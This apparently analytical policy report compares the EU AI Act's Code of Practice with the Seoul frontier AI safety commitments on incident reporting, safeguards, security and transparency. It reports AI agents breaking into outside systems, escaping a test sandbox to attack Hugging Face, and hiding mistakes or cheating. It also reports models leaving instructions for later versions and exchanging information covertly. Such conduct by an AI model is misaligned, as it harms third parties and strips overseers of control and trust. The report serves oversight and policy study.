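Other companies had similar accidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and it briefed the Commission. On 18 September, Google said one of its Gemini models had got into three companies' systems. According to Soares, the model had found information online and guessed login details that it believed were within the scope of the test.

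Companies discover some incidents only when they review their records. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reported that OpenAI identified the breach in August, while reviewing 50 petabytes of data after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox.

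That was late by the code's five-day standard for breaches. Even if OpenAI had identified the incident on the last day of August, the deadline would have been 5 September. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, admitted that it should have been much faster.

The code wouldn't have helped Australia, however. Commitment 9 requires companies to report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities under the AI Act, but not to the victim or to governments outside the EU. Paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments mentions only home governments and other trusted actors, so Australia wasn't entitled to a warning under that text either.

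Lehane said that OpenAI contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is "confident" that it has identified an incident, but the company didn't commit to a deadline. Confidence is a higher bar than the reasonable suspicion that starts the deadlines in the code, and a company can take a long time to reach it. Lehane also pointed out that some governments want a thorough analysis while others want to know straight away. The code provides for both, with a quick first report and a later account of the cause.

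The AI Office depends largely on companies and outside researchers to find incidents, because it has little capacity to search for them itself. It had around 125 staff in October 2026, according to The New Indian Express, and they had many other duties.

### OpenAI's own reporting framework

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, which here means model behaviour the company didn't intend or authorise. According to The Standard, employees can flag a possible case, and the safety and alignment teams then investigate and decide whether it warrants public disclosure. The process should allow OpenAI to publish before it can fully explain what happened.

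The company released six reports along with the framework, the earliest about a case from October 2025. Some models hid mistakes from users, inserted instructions for future versions of themselves, or uploaded files to the internet in order to cite them. Others exchanged information through software repositories or websites. In one case, during training, an unreleased model passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating.

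None of these examples obviously caused one of the Act's four harms, so OpenAI might never have reported them under the code. The framework therefore covers much of what the code treats only as near misses, and it informs the public as well as officials. The Seoul promise to "work toward information sharing" was presumably meant to encourage frameworks like this, though this one came more than two years later.

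The framework's weakness is that OpenAI decides what to publish. The company said the six reports were not a full account of known cases, did not reflect the full severity of incidents the framework covers, and did not indicate how often such behaviour occurs. It also published the framework after outsiders had exposed the wiki and RubyGems episodes. No outsider can require OpenAI to publish another report, and the company could withdraw the framework at any time.

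OpenAI presented it as a first step towards common standards, and Lehane later said the company supports setting reporting rules through legislation or regulation. OpenAI would still have to explain separately to the AI Office why an event did or didn't count as a serious incident, because a public post does not replace a report under Article 55.

### What the Commission has clarified

The Commission published its template for reports on models with systemic risk in November 2025. According to The Next Web, it came with guidance on what providers should include. Both help a company that has already decided to report, but they don't seem to settle whether an episode like the German wiki should be reported.

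Regnier's public statements partly make up for this. In September he said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they intend to take. In October he said that the law applies from the testing phase, which was clearer than anything in Article 55, but a spokesman's remark has less weight than written guidance.

The AI Office has also been asking about the cause of these accidents. Constantin reported that its first information requests covered whether companies run their models in environments the models can't escape. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should also clarify which safeguards they could require after an incident, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

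Experts disagreed over OpenAI's agents about whether a break-in counts as a reportable incident if it causes no further harm, and whether a company must report what an unreleased model does. As of mid-October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published guidance on either question. A signatory that is unsure can still report and rely on the recital that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

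## What does the code add on safeguards, security and internal responsibility?

The Seoul companies mostly promised to explain how they would protect their models and to put somebody in charge. The EU code requires a company's safeguards to withstand people who try to defeat them, and its security to be able to stop a kind of attacker that the code describes in some detail. The code also sets out who inside the company should manage, monitor and check the risks. It is weakest on staff who raise concerns, because it mentions not retaliating against them only as an example of good practice.

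Paragraph III of the UK government's text of the Seoul commitments covers both safeguards and security in a single sentence. Companies will "articulate" how they will choose and apply mitigations, such as changing how a system behaves and putting "robust security controls" on unreleased model weights. Read strictly, this only commits them to write an explanation, so a company could comply by clearly describing a weak filter, although it would have a problem under paragraph IV if the filter left risks above its thresholds. Paragraph V adds that companies should have processes to check whether their mitigations are adequate and to find more if they aren't.

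In the Seoul commitments' list of best practices, companies promise to "invest in" cybersecurity and protection against insiders. A company could keep that promise by spending a lot on security and still have its model weights stolen. In paragraph VI, companies promise to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources", but the paragraph doesn't specify what kind of person should receive them.

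### Safeguards that people will try to break

Under Commitment 5 of the European Commission's final text, safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The chapter's two examples of such pressure are jailbreaking, where someone words a request so that it gets around the model's restrictions, and fine-tuning attacks, where someone trains the model a little further to remove its tendency to refuse.

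The chapter doesn't specify how robust is "sufficiently" robust, and a filter that blocks nearly every attempt can still fail against a patient attacker. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of attempts to get instructions for a weapon, and each attempt is independent. Somebody who tries 500 times has about a 99% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). If the company closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰) until the person opens another account. The filter alone would be nearly useless in this case, so a company has to judge its safeguards together.

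Safeguards must also suit the way the company releases the model. A filter on the company's servers can work well for a model that customers use over the internet. But if people can download the weights, they can run the model without the filter and train away its refusals. For such a model, removing dangerous material from the training data may be more useful. The chapter gives this as an example of a safeguard, along with monitoring the model's inputs and outputs and limiting access to vetted users.

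No company has to use any particular safeguard from the list. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the field had few established solutions and that a fixed set of safeguards could become outdated or even counterproductive. This is a good reason, but the AI Office therefore has to judge whether a company's safeguards work, rather than just check them against the list.

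Under the chapter's testing rules, a company must test its safeguards more broadly and deeply the more its decision to release a model depends on them. A weak filter matters little if the model can't help anyone build a weapon, but if the filter is the main reason the company considers the model safe, the company must try thoroughly to break it. The company must also consider whether people have already bypassed its safeguards and how likely the safeguards are to become less effective.

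Strong safeguards can also block useful work. A filter that refuses every question about viruses would hinder vaccine researchers as well as terrorists. The chapter's opening principles encourage more targeted methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing a model's value for medicine, but they don't require a company to measure how much its safeguards hinder legitimate users.

### The attacker a company must be able to stop

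Theft of a model's weights can undo all of these safeguards. RAND, an American research organisation, explained in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* that a thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. The thief also avoids most of the cost. RAND cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4 and put the computing cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

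Commitment 6 of the code requires each company to set a Security Goal, which names the attackers its security must protect against. The company chooses the goal, but it must include at least two kinds of attacker, insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The European Commission's glossary describes the outside group as:

- roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals;
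- working for several months on the operation, with a total budget of up to €1 million;
- already equipped with major infrastructure for cyber-attacks;
- without any existing access to the company.

If such a group worked for six months, its budget would be about €16,700 per person per month, including anything it bought for the attack. A group with that budget would be a capable criminal gang rather than an intelligence service.

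The goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", so a company that expects a foreign government to try to steal its model has to plan for that. It must also take account of its models' current and future capabilities. But the company decides which threat actors it expects. It could argue that no government would try to steal its model, and the AI Office would need a reason to disagree. The Seoul text doesn't describe any attacker, so even the code's minimum is a clear improvement.

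### What happened to the RAND security levels?

Earlier drafts of the code set a named level of security taken from RAND, which had interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. RAND sorted attackers into five categories by their resources and skills and identified 38 ways to steal model weights. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop the corresponding category of attacker.

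| | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Well-resourced non-state groups and insiders | Well-resourced non-state groups and insiders, human or AI | The ten-person group; insiders, human or AI; others the company expects |
| RAND level | SL3, with SL4 or above encouraged if the company expects states to attack | At least SL3 or equivalent, with higher levels as the measures specify | None |
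| What the company protects | Unreleased weights and related assets, such as unpublished algorithmic insights | The same, with training data and training code named too | The model and its physical infrastructure |

The minimum probably didn't fall much, because both drafts matched SL3 to well-resourced non-state attackers, and the final text describes the same kind of attacker. But the final text no longer sets a recognised level that outsiders could use to compare companies. It mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a company may compare its security with in the Model Report. It also drops the drafts' explicit push towards SL4, which matters most for models that states would want to steal.

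The drafters said in the second draft that they had added the level because people wanted more concrete rules, and that they expected feedback on it. They published no reason for removing it. A fixed level could have become outdated, as they had feared safeguards would, but the words "or equivalent" in the third draft already gave companies some room.

The narrower list of what to protect may be a bigger loss. Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that make a model better or cheaper to train. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that leaking them could in some cases make dangerous capabilities easier to achieve. It identifies 44 ways to obtain them and proposes five security levels for them too. Someone who learned a lab's methods could train a similar model without safeguards, though they would still need the data and computing power.

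These insights are much harder to protect than weights, because an engineer can pass on an idea in a short conversation, while weights are a very large file. This may be why the final text concentrates on the weights, as the Seoul commitments do.

### From passwords to background checks

Appendix 4 of the code lists the security measures in five groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| General security | Strong logins, email filters against phishing, regular software updates |
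| Stored weights | A register of every copy, encryption, alerts when somebody copies weights to an unmanaged device |
| Software that can reach the weights | Access only for people who need it, checked at least every six months; limits on how fast data can leave |
| Insiders | Background checks, staff training, isolated environments for models |
| Checking that it all works | Simulated attacks, rewards for finding flaws, a team that responds to alerts |

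Limiting how fast data can leave a company's network protects model weights because the weights are so large. If they took up two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them, which would give the security team time to notice.

A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in its Model Report. It may also introduce measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. Protection must continue until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it must still protect an old model that it no longer sells but keeps on its servers. Seoul's commitment to "robust security controls" could include all of this, but a missing register or an unencrypted copy would not in itself break that commitment.

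### The model as an insider

The Seoul text doesn't define an insider. The European Commission's glossary includes AI models as well as people. A model counts as an insider threat if it copies its own weights out of the company or sabotages the training of another model. Companies must therefore run models in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can reach, and check training data for signs of tampering.

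In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, which showed why isolation matters. Commitment 6 fits that episode poorly, because its purpose is to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft of the company's own models, and the agents attacked somebody else's servers. A better sandbox might have stopped them, but the duty to contain them comes more naturally from Commitment 5, since loss of control is one of the four risks every signatory must reduce to an acceptable level. Commitment 5 doesn't list sandboxes among its examples, and the drafters could usefully add them so that a company couldn't treat isolation as a precaution against theft alone.

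### When a company doesn't have to protect its model

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. RAND's report similarly argues that securing one copy of a model has no value once anyone can get another.

The exemption is sensible, but the chapter doesn't specify whether to compare models overall or skill by skill. Suppose a company's model scores 70% on a coding test and 40% on a biology test, while the best downloadable model scores 80% and 35%. Since signatories agreed to interpret the chapter in light of its aim, the better reading is that a model is exempt only if it is weaker in every capability that matters for systemic risk, so the company's model would still need protection because it is better at biology.

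A company could also stop applying all of Commitment 6 to its model, including the sandboxes, as soon as a rival released a stronger model for download. Article 55 of the AI Act would still require adequate security and contains no such exemption, so a cautious company would keep at least the basic measures. The exemption hardly weakens the Seoul promise, because a model that is clearly behind a downloadable one is unlikely to count as frontier AI under the Seoul definition.

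### Four jobs inside the company

Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles:

1. **Oversight.** A committee of the board, or another independent body, supervises how the company manages risk.
2. **Ownership.** The executives who run research and products manage the risks their work creates.
3. **Support and monitoring.** Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps them and keeps watch, including by carrying out risk assessments.
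4. **Assurance.** An internal auditor or similar person, with outside help where appropriate, tells the board whether the system is adequate.

The third executive must not also be in charge of research or product development, because someone whose success depends on releasing a model on time has a reason to find its risks acceptable. The code's second draft took this structure from the "Three Lines" model, which separates those who run a business from those who monitor its risks and those who audit both.

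The code doesn't strictly require this separation. It requires companies to define all four roles and allocate them in a way that suits their structure, and it presumes that a company has met this requirement if it follows the detailed arrangement, including the separation. A company could choose another arrangement, but it would have to show that it works. To qualify for the presumption, a small company needs an individual executive to monitor risk, but the code doesn't expressly bar that person from running products too.

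Risk owners also manage the response to serious incidents, so the head of research may lead the response to an accident that their own project caused. They know the system best but also have the most to lose from admitting what happened. OpenAI officials decided not to disclose their agents' use of the German wiki, which shows why it matters who makes such choices, although it isn't publicly known which executives were involved. The monitoring executive and the board committee can challenge the risk owner if they hear about the incident.

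The board must also oversee whether people in these roles get appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. Seoul's "sufficient resources" could cover the same things, but naming computing power is useful because safety and product teams may need the same chips. The code sets no minimum share, so a company could give its safety team 1% of its computing power and call that appropriate.

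### Staff who speak up

Measure 8.3 requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture", but the seven items it lists are only examples of such a culture. They include letting staff challenge decisions about risk, finding through anonymous surveys that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy.

The last example is that the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. This was a separate commitment in the European Commission's third draft. Turning it into an example weakened it, because a company that dismissed a whistleblower would no longer be breaking an express promise. The AI Office could still use the dismissal as evidence of an unhealthy risk culture, but the company could respond by citing its surveys and training.

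The wording became broader. The third draft protected a "worker" who informed the AI Office or national authorities. The final text covers "any person" with information from work they did for the company, which would include a contractor. The person must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The text lists dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad evaluations and a hostile workplace as forms of retaliation. It also refers to a person "publishing or providing" information to competent authorities, but it is unclear whether this protects somebody who goes to the press.

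Tomek Korbak said OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with METR. Even a firm commitment to non-retaliation probably wouldn't have covered him, because METR is not a competent authority.

EU law gives some whistleblowers stronger protection than the code does. The chapter doesn't change the duties under the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to reports of breaches of the Act. A researcher in Paris could rely on the national law that implements the directive, but one in San Francisco may not be able to, and most of the companies that signed both documents are American. The directive covers breaches of law, while the code's example covers any information about systemic risk, including dangers that break no law. The Seoul commitments don't mention whistleblowers, so the code adds something here even in its weaker final form.

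### How much of this was new?

The code adds less in these areas than the length of the chapter suggests, at least judging by what companies had already published. Lily Stelling and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, compared the code's third draft with safety frameworks, model cards and similar public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies.

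That figure covers all sixteen commitments in the draft, including those on safeguards, security, responsibility and retaliation, so it can't show how common any one measure was. The researchers also didn't assess whether the companies complied. The statement "we restrict access to model weights" would count as relevant even if the company's restrictions fell far short of Appendix 4.

Companies had written about most of the subjects, but often less precisely than the code requires. This helps explain why CSET concluded a few months later that the chapter went far beyond industry practice. But CSET's evidence was mainly about missing risk thresholds and thin testing for dangerous capabilities, so its conclusion is less well supported for security and internal responsibility.

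The companies' 2026 documents contain parts of the structure in Commitment 8. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a role in outside reviews of Risk Reports that resembles the code's oversight and assurance roles. OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment gives employees a way to flag cases. The code treats such a channel as a sign of a healthy risk culture if the company acts on the reports.

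Neither company's document proves that the arrangement works. Outside researchers' findings are better evidence, because those researchers tried to get past the safeguards. They found weaknesses in both companies' monitoring of their own agents.

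## Which Seoul promises were weakened or left out?

The EU code weakened the Seoul promise of public transparency, probably more than any other. Under the Seoul commitments, companies promised to publish how they manage severe risks unless they had a good reason to hold something back. Signatories of the code have to publish only summaries, and only when publication is necessary to deal with the risk. About half of the best practices listed in the Seoul commitments moved to other EU rules, became optional or disappeared. Governments also lost their role in setting thresholds, and companies no longer have to plan how they would stop work on a model.

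### Publication is no longer the default

The table compares paragraph VII of the Seoul text with Measure 10.2 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues.

| | Seoul, paragraph VII | The chapter, Measure 10.2 |
|---|---|---|
| When must a company publish? | Always, unless an exception applies | "If and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks" |
| What must it publish? | How it is implementing paragraphs I–VI | Summaries of its Framework and Model Reports, and of updates to them |
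| What may it leave out for safety? | Details that would increase risk | Details that would undermine its safeguards or security |
| What may it leave out for business reasons? | Sensitive commercial information, if the harm would be disproportionate to the benefit to society | Sensitive commercial information |
| Which models are exempt? | None | Similarly safe or safer models |

A company might test whether its new model helps people make biological weapons and prefer not to publish the results. Paragraph VII lets it withhold them only if an exception applies, whereas Measure 10.2 requires publication only if it would help somebody assess or reduce the risk. The company makes that judgement first, though the AI Office can ask for records of its key decisions and disagree. An outsider who finds no summary on the company's website can't tell whether the company broke the code or decided that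 publication wasn't necessary.

Publication will sometimes clearly be necessary. If a model is very good at finding flaws in software, hospitals and banks need to know before criminals start using it, so a public warning directly reduces the risk. Publishing a testing method also makes it easier for researchers to find mistakes in it. The chapter's instruction to interpret each measure in light of its aim favours publication, at least for a company's most capable models, because outsiders find things that regulators miss. Independent researchers, for example, exposed what OpenAI's agents had done on RubyGems. A company could still reply that the AI Office and its outside evaluators have already checked everything.

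The chapter also gives business secrets more protection than the Seoul text does. For example, a company might find that its filter fails in 8% of attempts to get past it, and that publishing the figure would drive customers away. Under the Seoul text, the company has to weigh that loss against the benefit to society, such as warning other firms not to rely on the filter. The chapter lets the company remove sensitive commercial information without considering that benefit. The company would still have to give a high-level description of its results and safeguards, but "our filter blocks most attempts" might be enough.

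Paragraph VII also covers more subjects. It requires companies to tell the public how they keep their paragraph VI promises to follow their own rules and give staff enough resources. The chapter doesn't require a company to publish even a summary of its yearly Framework review, so a signatory that skipped a promised test could leave that out of everything it publishes.

Measure 10.2 is more specific than the Seoul promise about what a company must publish. It names the documents, requires updates, and requires the summary of a Model Report to describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment. A company could publish a general blog post about responsible AI and claim to have kept the Seoul promise. Neither text sets a deadline for publishing information about a particular model.

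The exemption for similarly safe models matters little to the public when the model is small or old, since the Seoul definition of frontier AI wouldn't cover such a model anyway. It matters more for a new version of a flagship model that scores the same as the last one. Measure 10.2 also doesn't specify whether a model must qualify for every risk, as it must to be exempt from updating its Model Report every six months. Measure 10.2 should require this too, because otherwise a company could avoid publishing anything about a model with dangerous new cyber skills by pointing out that it is harmless in biology.

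The drafters probably made publication conditional because of Article 55 of the AI Act, which obliges providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but not to inform the public. A general duty to publish would have had little basis in it. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs and vice-chairs mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", though they didn't link either to this measure. The condition also weakens Meta's complaint that the code went beyond the Act, since signatories only have to publish what helps them carry out a duty they already have.

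### Do confidential reports make up for the loss?

The AI Office receives far more information than the public was likely to get under the Seoul commitments, including full test results, and it can act on that information. Companies may also be more candid with a regulator that must keep their secrets than on a website that rivals and attackers can read. A full confidential report is probably more useful for stopping a dangerous release than a public one with little detail.

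But customers, researchers and governments outside Europe can't use a report they never see, or judge whether the AI Office has examined it properly. They also lose the publicity that enforcement of the Seoul commitments depended on.

In April 2025, for example, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document that describes what a model can do and how the company tested it. Fortune pointed out that Google had promised in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. A spokesperson replied that the model had been tested before release. Anyone could see that the card was missing, so a journalist could ask about it. If the code had applied then, the AI Office would have had a Model Report, or at least an interim one, but the public might still have had nothing. It would also have been harder to show that Google had broken a promise.

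Publicity doesn't always work, however. In November 2025, nine months after the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared eight companies' practices with the EU code. It listed no safety framework for Z.ai, which had joined the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai.

Confidential reports are therefore a good substitute for public ones where a regulator has power over the company and enough staff to use that power, but they do little for anyone else. The AI Office could publish its assessment of the reports with the secrets removed, so that outsiders could at least see what standard it applies.

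### What outsiders do, and who is told

In paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, companies promise to explain how outsiders, if any, help assess a model's risks, the adequacy of the company's safety framework, and whether the company follows it. These outsiders include civil society, academics and the public as well as governments. The paragraph doesn't expressly require companies to publish the explanation, but it falls under the commitments' outcome on transparency to outsiders, so explaining privately to one regulator would hardly meet its purpose.

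Under the chapter, most of that explanation goes to the AI Office. Besides describing outside input generally in its Framework, a company must explain in each Model Report whether such input influenced the decision on that model, what part independent evaluators' findings played, and why it chose those evaluators. This gives the AI Office more than paragraph VIII promised, because the company must give a new explanation for each model. The public may learn none of it, since Measure 10.2 doesn't require the published summary to mention outsiders.

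The chapter also covers only part of paragraph VIII. No measure specifically requires a company to explain whether outsiders considered its Framework adequate or checked that the company follows it. External auditors can help the company's board with both questions, but the chapter requires this only "as appropriate".

The chapter makes involving ordinary people mostly optional. A company may use surveys and community consultations to learn about a risk, and it may hold regular talks with affected groups once a model is on the market. The chapter lists these methods alongside others, so a company could comply without using any of them. In a recital, signatories recognise the importance of involving "expert or lay representatives of civil society".

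Developers must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators to test models after release, and a procedure for disclosing flaws, whether or not publication is necessary. An academic may therefore find it easier to learn how to apply to test a model than what earlier testers found.

### Investment in better safety methods

In paragraph V, the Seoul companies promised to "continually invest" in better ways to assess risks, define thresholds and make safeguards effective. The chapter has no matching commitment. In its recitals, which can help the AI Office interpret duties but don't create them, signatories recognise that managing systemic risk merits "significant investment of time and resources" and that the chapter should encourage them to advance the state of the art.

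This matters most when the best available method isn't good enough. Suppose the best known test for whether a model hides its intentions catches only half of the cases. A signatory that uses this test has met the chapter's requirement for a state-of-the-art evaluation. It has to allow for the missed cases in its safety margin, which gives it a reason to want a better test. But the chapter lets it wait for somebody else to develop one, whereas under paragraph V it promised to help.

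The chapter preserves more of the rest of paragraph V. The companies promised to monitor whether their safeguards are adequate, and the chapter requires its signatories to keep assessing this throughout a model's life. The companies also promised to take account of new science and best practice, and the chapter requires signatories to keep their Frameworks at least state of the art, so they can't simply ignore a better method that other researchers have established.

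The omitted promise to invest continually was easy to keep because the Seoul text doesn't specify an amount or a share of spending. A large company could claim to meet it by employing two researchers.

### What happened to the best practices?

The list of best practices before the numbered paragraphs contains eight promises:

| Seoul best practice | Where the subject appears in EU rules | Result |
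|---|---|---|
| Internal and external red-teaming | Tests for each systemic risk, usually with independent evaluators | Became a firmer duty |
| Work toward information sharing | Reports to the AI Office; sharing between companies appears in a recital | Firmer towards the regulator, otherwise a principle |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Commitment 6 | Became a firmer duty |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | Among the listed security measures, and an example of monitoring after release | Partly kept |
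| Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | Article 50 of the AI Act and a separate code | Moved |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Mostly documentation for regulators and firms that build on the model | Moved and weakened |
| Prioritise research on risks to society | Optional monitoring methods and a recital | Mostly a principle |
| Help address the world's greatest challenges | No equivalent duty | Vanished |

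Even companies that made these promises may overlook the Seoul list. In its Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, Anthropic matches its practices with its voluntary commitments. Under cybersecurity, rewards for finding flaws and the labelling of AI-generated content, it cites other pledges but not the Seoul commitments, which cover all three.

Labelling probably gained the most from being handled outside the safety chapter, which mentions watermarks only as a way for a company to monitor its model's inputs and outputs. Article 50 of the AI Act covers the marking of AI-generated content, and companies can also sign a separate code on it. According to OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), the company endorsed both codes. It uses Content Credentials, which record where a file came from, and SynthID watermarks, which can survive when that record is lost. It was extending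 these methods from images to audio and working towards text, which the Seoul promise didn't cover.

The Seoul companies promised to help users understand whether something is AI-generated. A watermark that only software can read doesn't help someone looking at a fake photograph unless the app they're using displays a label. OpenAI acknowledges that labels can be lost when content moves between platforms.

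The code narrows the audience for the Seoul promise to report publicly on capabilities and limitations. Its transparency chapter requires companies to document their models, but mainly for regulators and other firms. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies must keep this documentation up to date and give relevant information to firms that want to build on the model. The AI Office and national authorities can request the documentation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Patients who use a medical chatbot therefore depend on the firm that built it to pass on what it learns about the model's limitations.

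The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* only encouraged companies to consider publishing this documentation. The AI Act does require them to publish a summary of the content used to train a model, which the Seoul text doesn't mention. Such a summary can help a newspaper find out whether a company used its articles, but users can't learn from it what the model does badly.

The chapter mostly encourages the research on societal risks that companies promised at Seoul, rather than requiring it. When a signatory lists the risks its own model might pose, it must consider risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes, among others. If it concludes that a risk isn't systemic, it doesn't have to do anything more about that risk. The chapter also gives it little reason to study harms that build up across many companies' models, and mentions supporting independent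 research only as one example of how to monitor a model after release.

Some companies do such research anyway. Anthropic has published six editions of its Economic Index, which uses millions of anonymised conversations to study how people use AI across the economy, and it shares the underlying data.

The promise to help with the world's greatest challenges is the easiest to give up. It specifies no challenge and no amount of effort, so nobody could show that a company had broken it. It also has little to do with assessing or reducing risk. Anthropic's hub describes public-benefit work, such as a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation on health, education and economic mobility, but links it to other pledges, including the separate Seoul AI Business Pledge, rather than to the Seoul commitments.

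### What companies publish in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish more than a narrow reading of Measure 10.2 requires. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the Framework that the EU code requires. OpenAI (2026) released it on 28 May, almost ten months after the EU duties began, and still bases its own approach to the most serious risks on its older Preparedness Framework.

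The summary of OpenAI's Framework runs to about twenty pages and describes three risk tiers each for cyber-attacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the second CBRN tier if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline is useful because OpenAI can't make a new model look harmless by comparing it with last year's. The summary omits the size of OpenAI's safety margins and its forecasts of when its models will reach the next tier, although the full Framework must contain those forecasts.

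OpenAI's summary contains no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be true, but the chapter requires measurable tiers for all four named risks. Either OpenAI's full Framework contains tiers that the summary omits, or the company doesn't meet this requirement. Outsiders can raise the question only because OpenAI published the summary, which is a good argument for requiring publication.

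OpenAI says it "may solicit" input from outside experts, including independent evaluators, and gives examples of what they might do. This probably satisfies paragraph VIII, in which companies promised only to explain outsiders' role, but OpenAI doesn't say how often it seeks such input or whether the advice changes its decisions.

Anthropic publishes its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. With each new model family, it also releases a system card, a detailed account of capabilities and safety tests. Every three to six months it adds a Risk Report, which explains whether it will continue developing and deploying its models given their risks. Anthropic could stop publishing that reasoning without breaking Measure 10.2, which doesn't require the published summary to include it.

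Google uses one framework for both purposes. The current version is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. Google DeepMind also publishes safety reports on individual models, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and summarises them in model cards. The framework used in that report covers CBRN information, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory approach to misalignment.

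*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary in the Substack newsletter Frontier Risk, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't need separate compliance documents. A single framework is easier to follow because readers don't have to work out which document contains a particular promise. But two documents make it clearer which promises a company considers legally necessary and which it could drop more freely.

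The EU code did little to bring about these practices. Google published the first version of its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments and more than a year before the code.

State laws in the United States now require some of the publication that the code leaves conditional. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish a safety framework, and OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet both this duty and the EU code. According to an unofficial summary by TensorFeed, developers must also publish a report before deploying a model, summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of third-party evaluators, and violations can cost up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to publish information about their safety protocols. These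 laws restore much of paragraph VII and a little of paragraph VIII for the companies they cover, but they focus on catastrophic harm, so those companies could still publish very little about subjects such as political manipulation.
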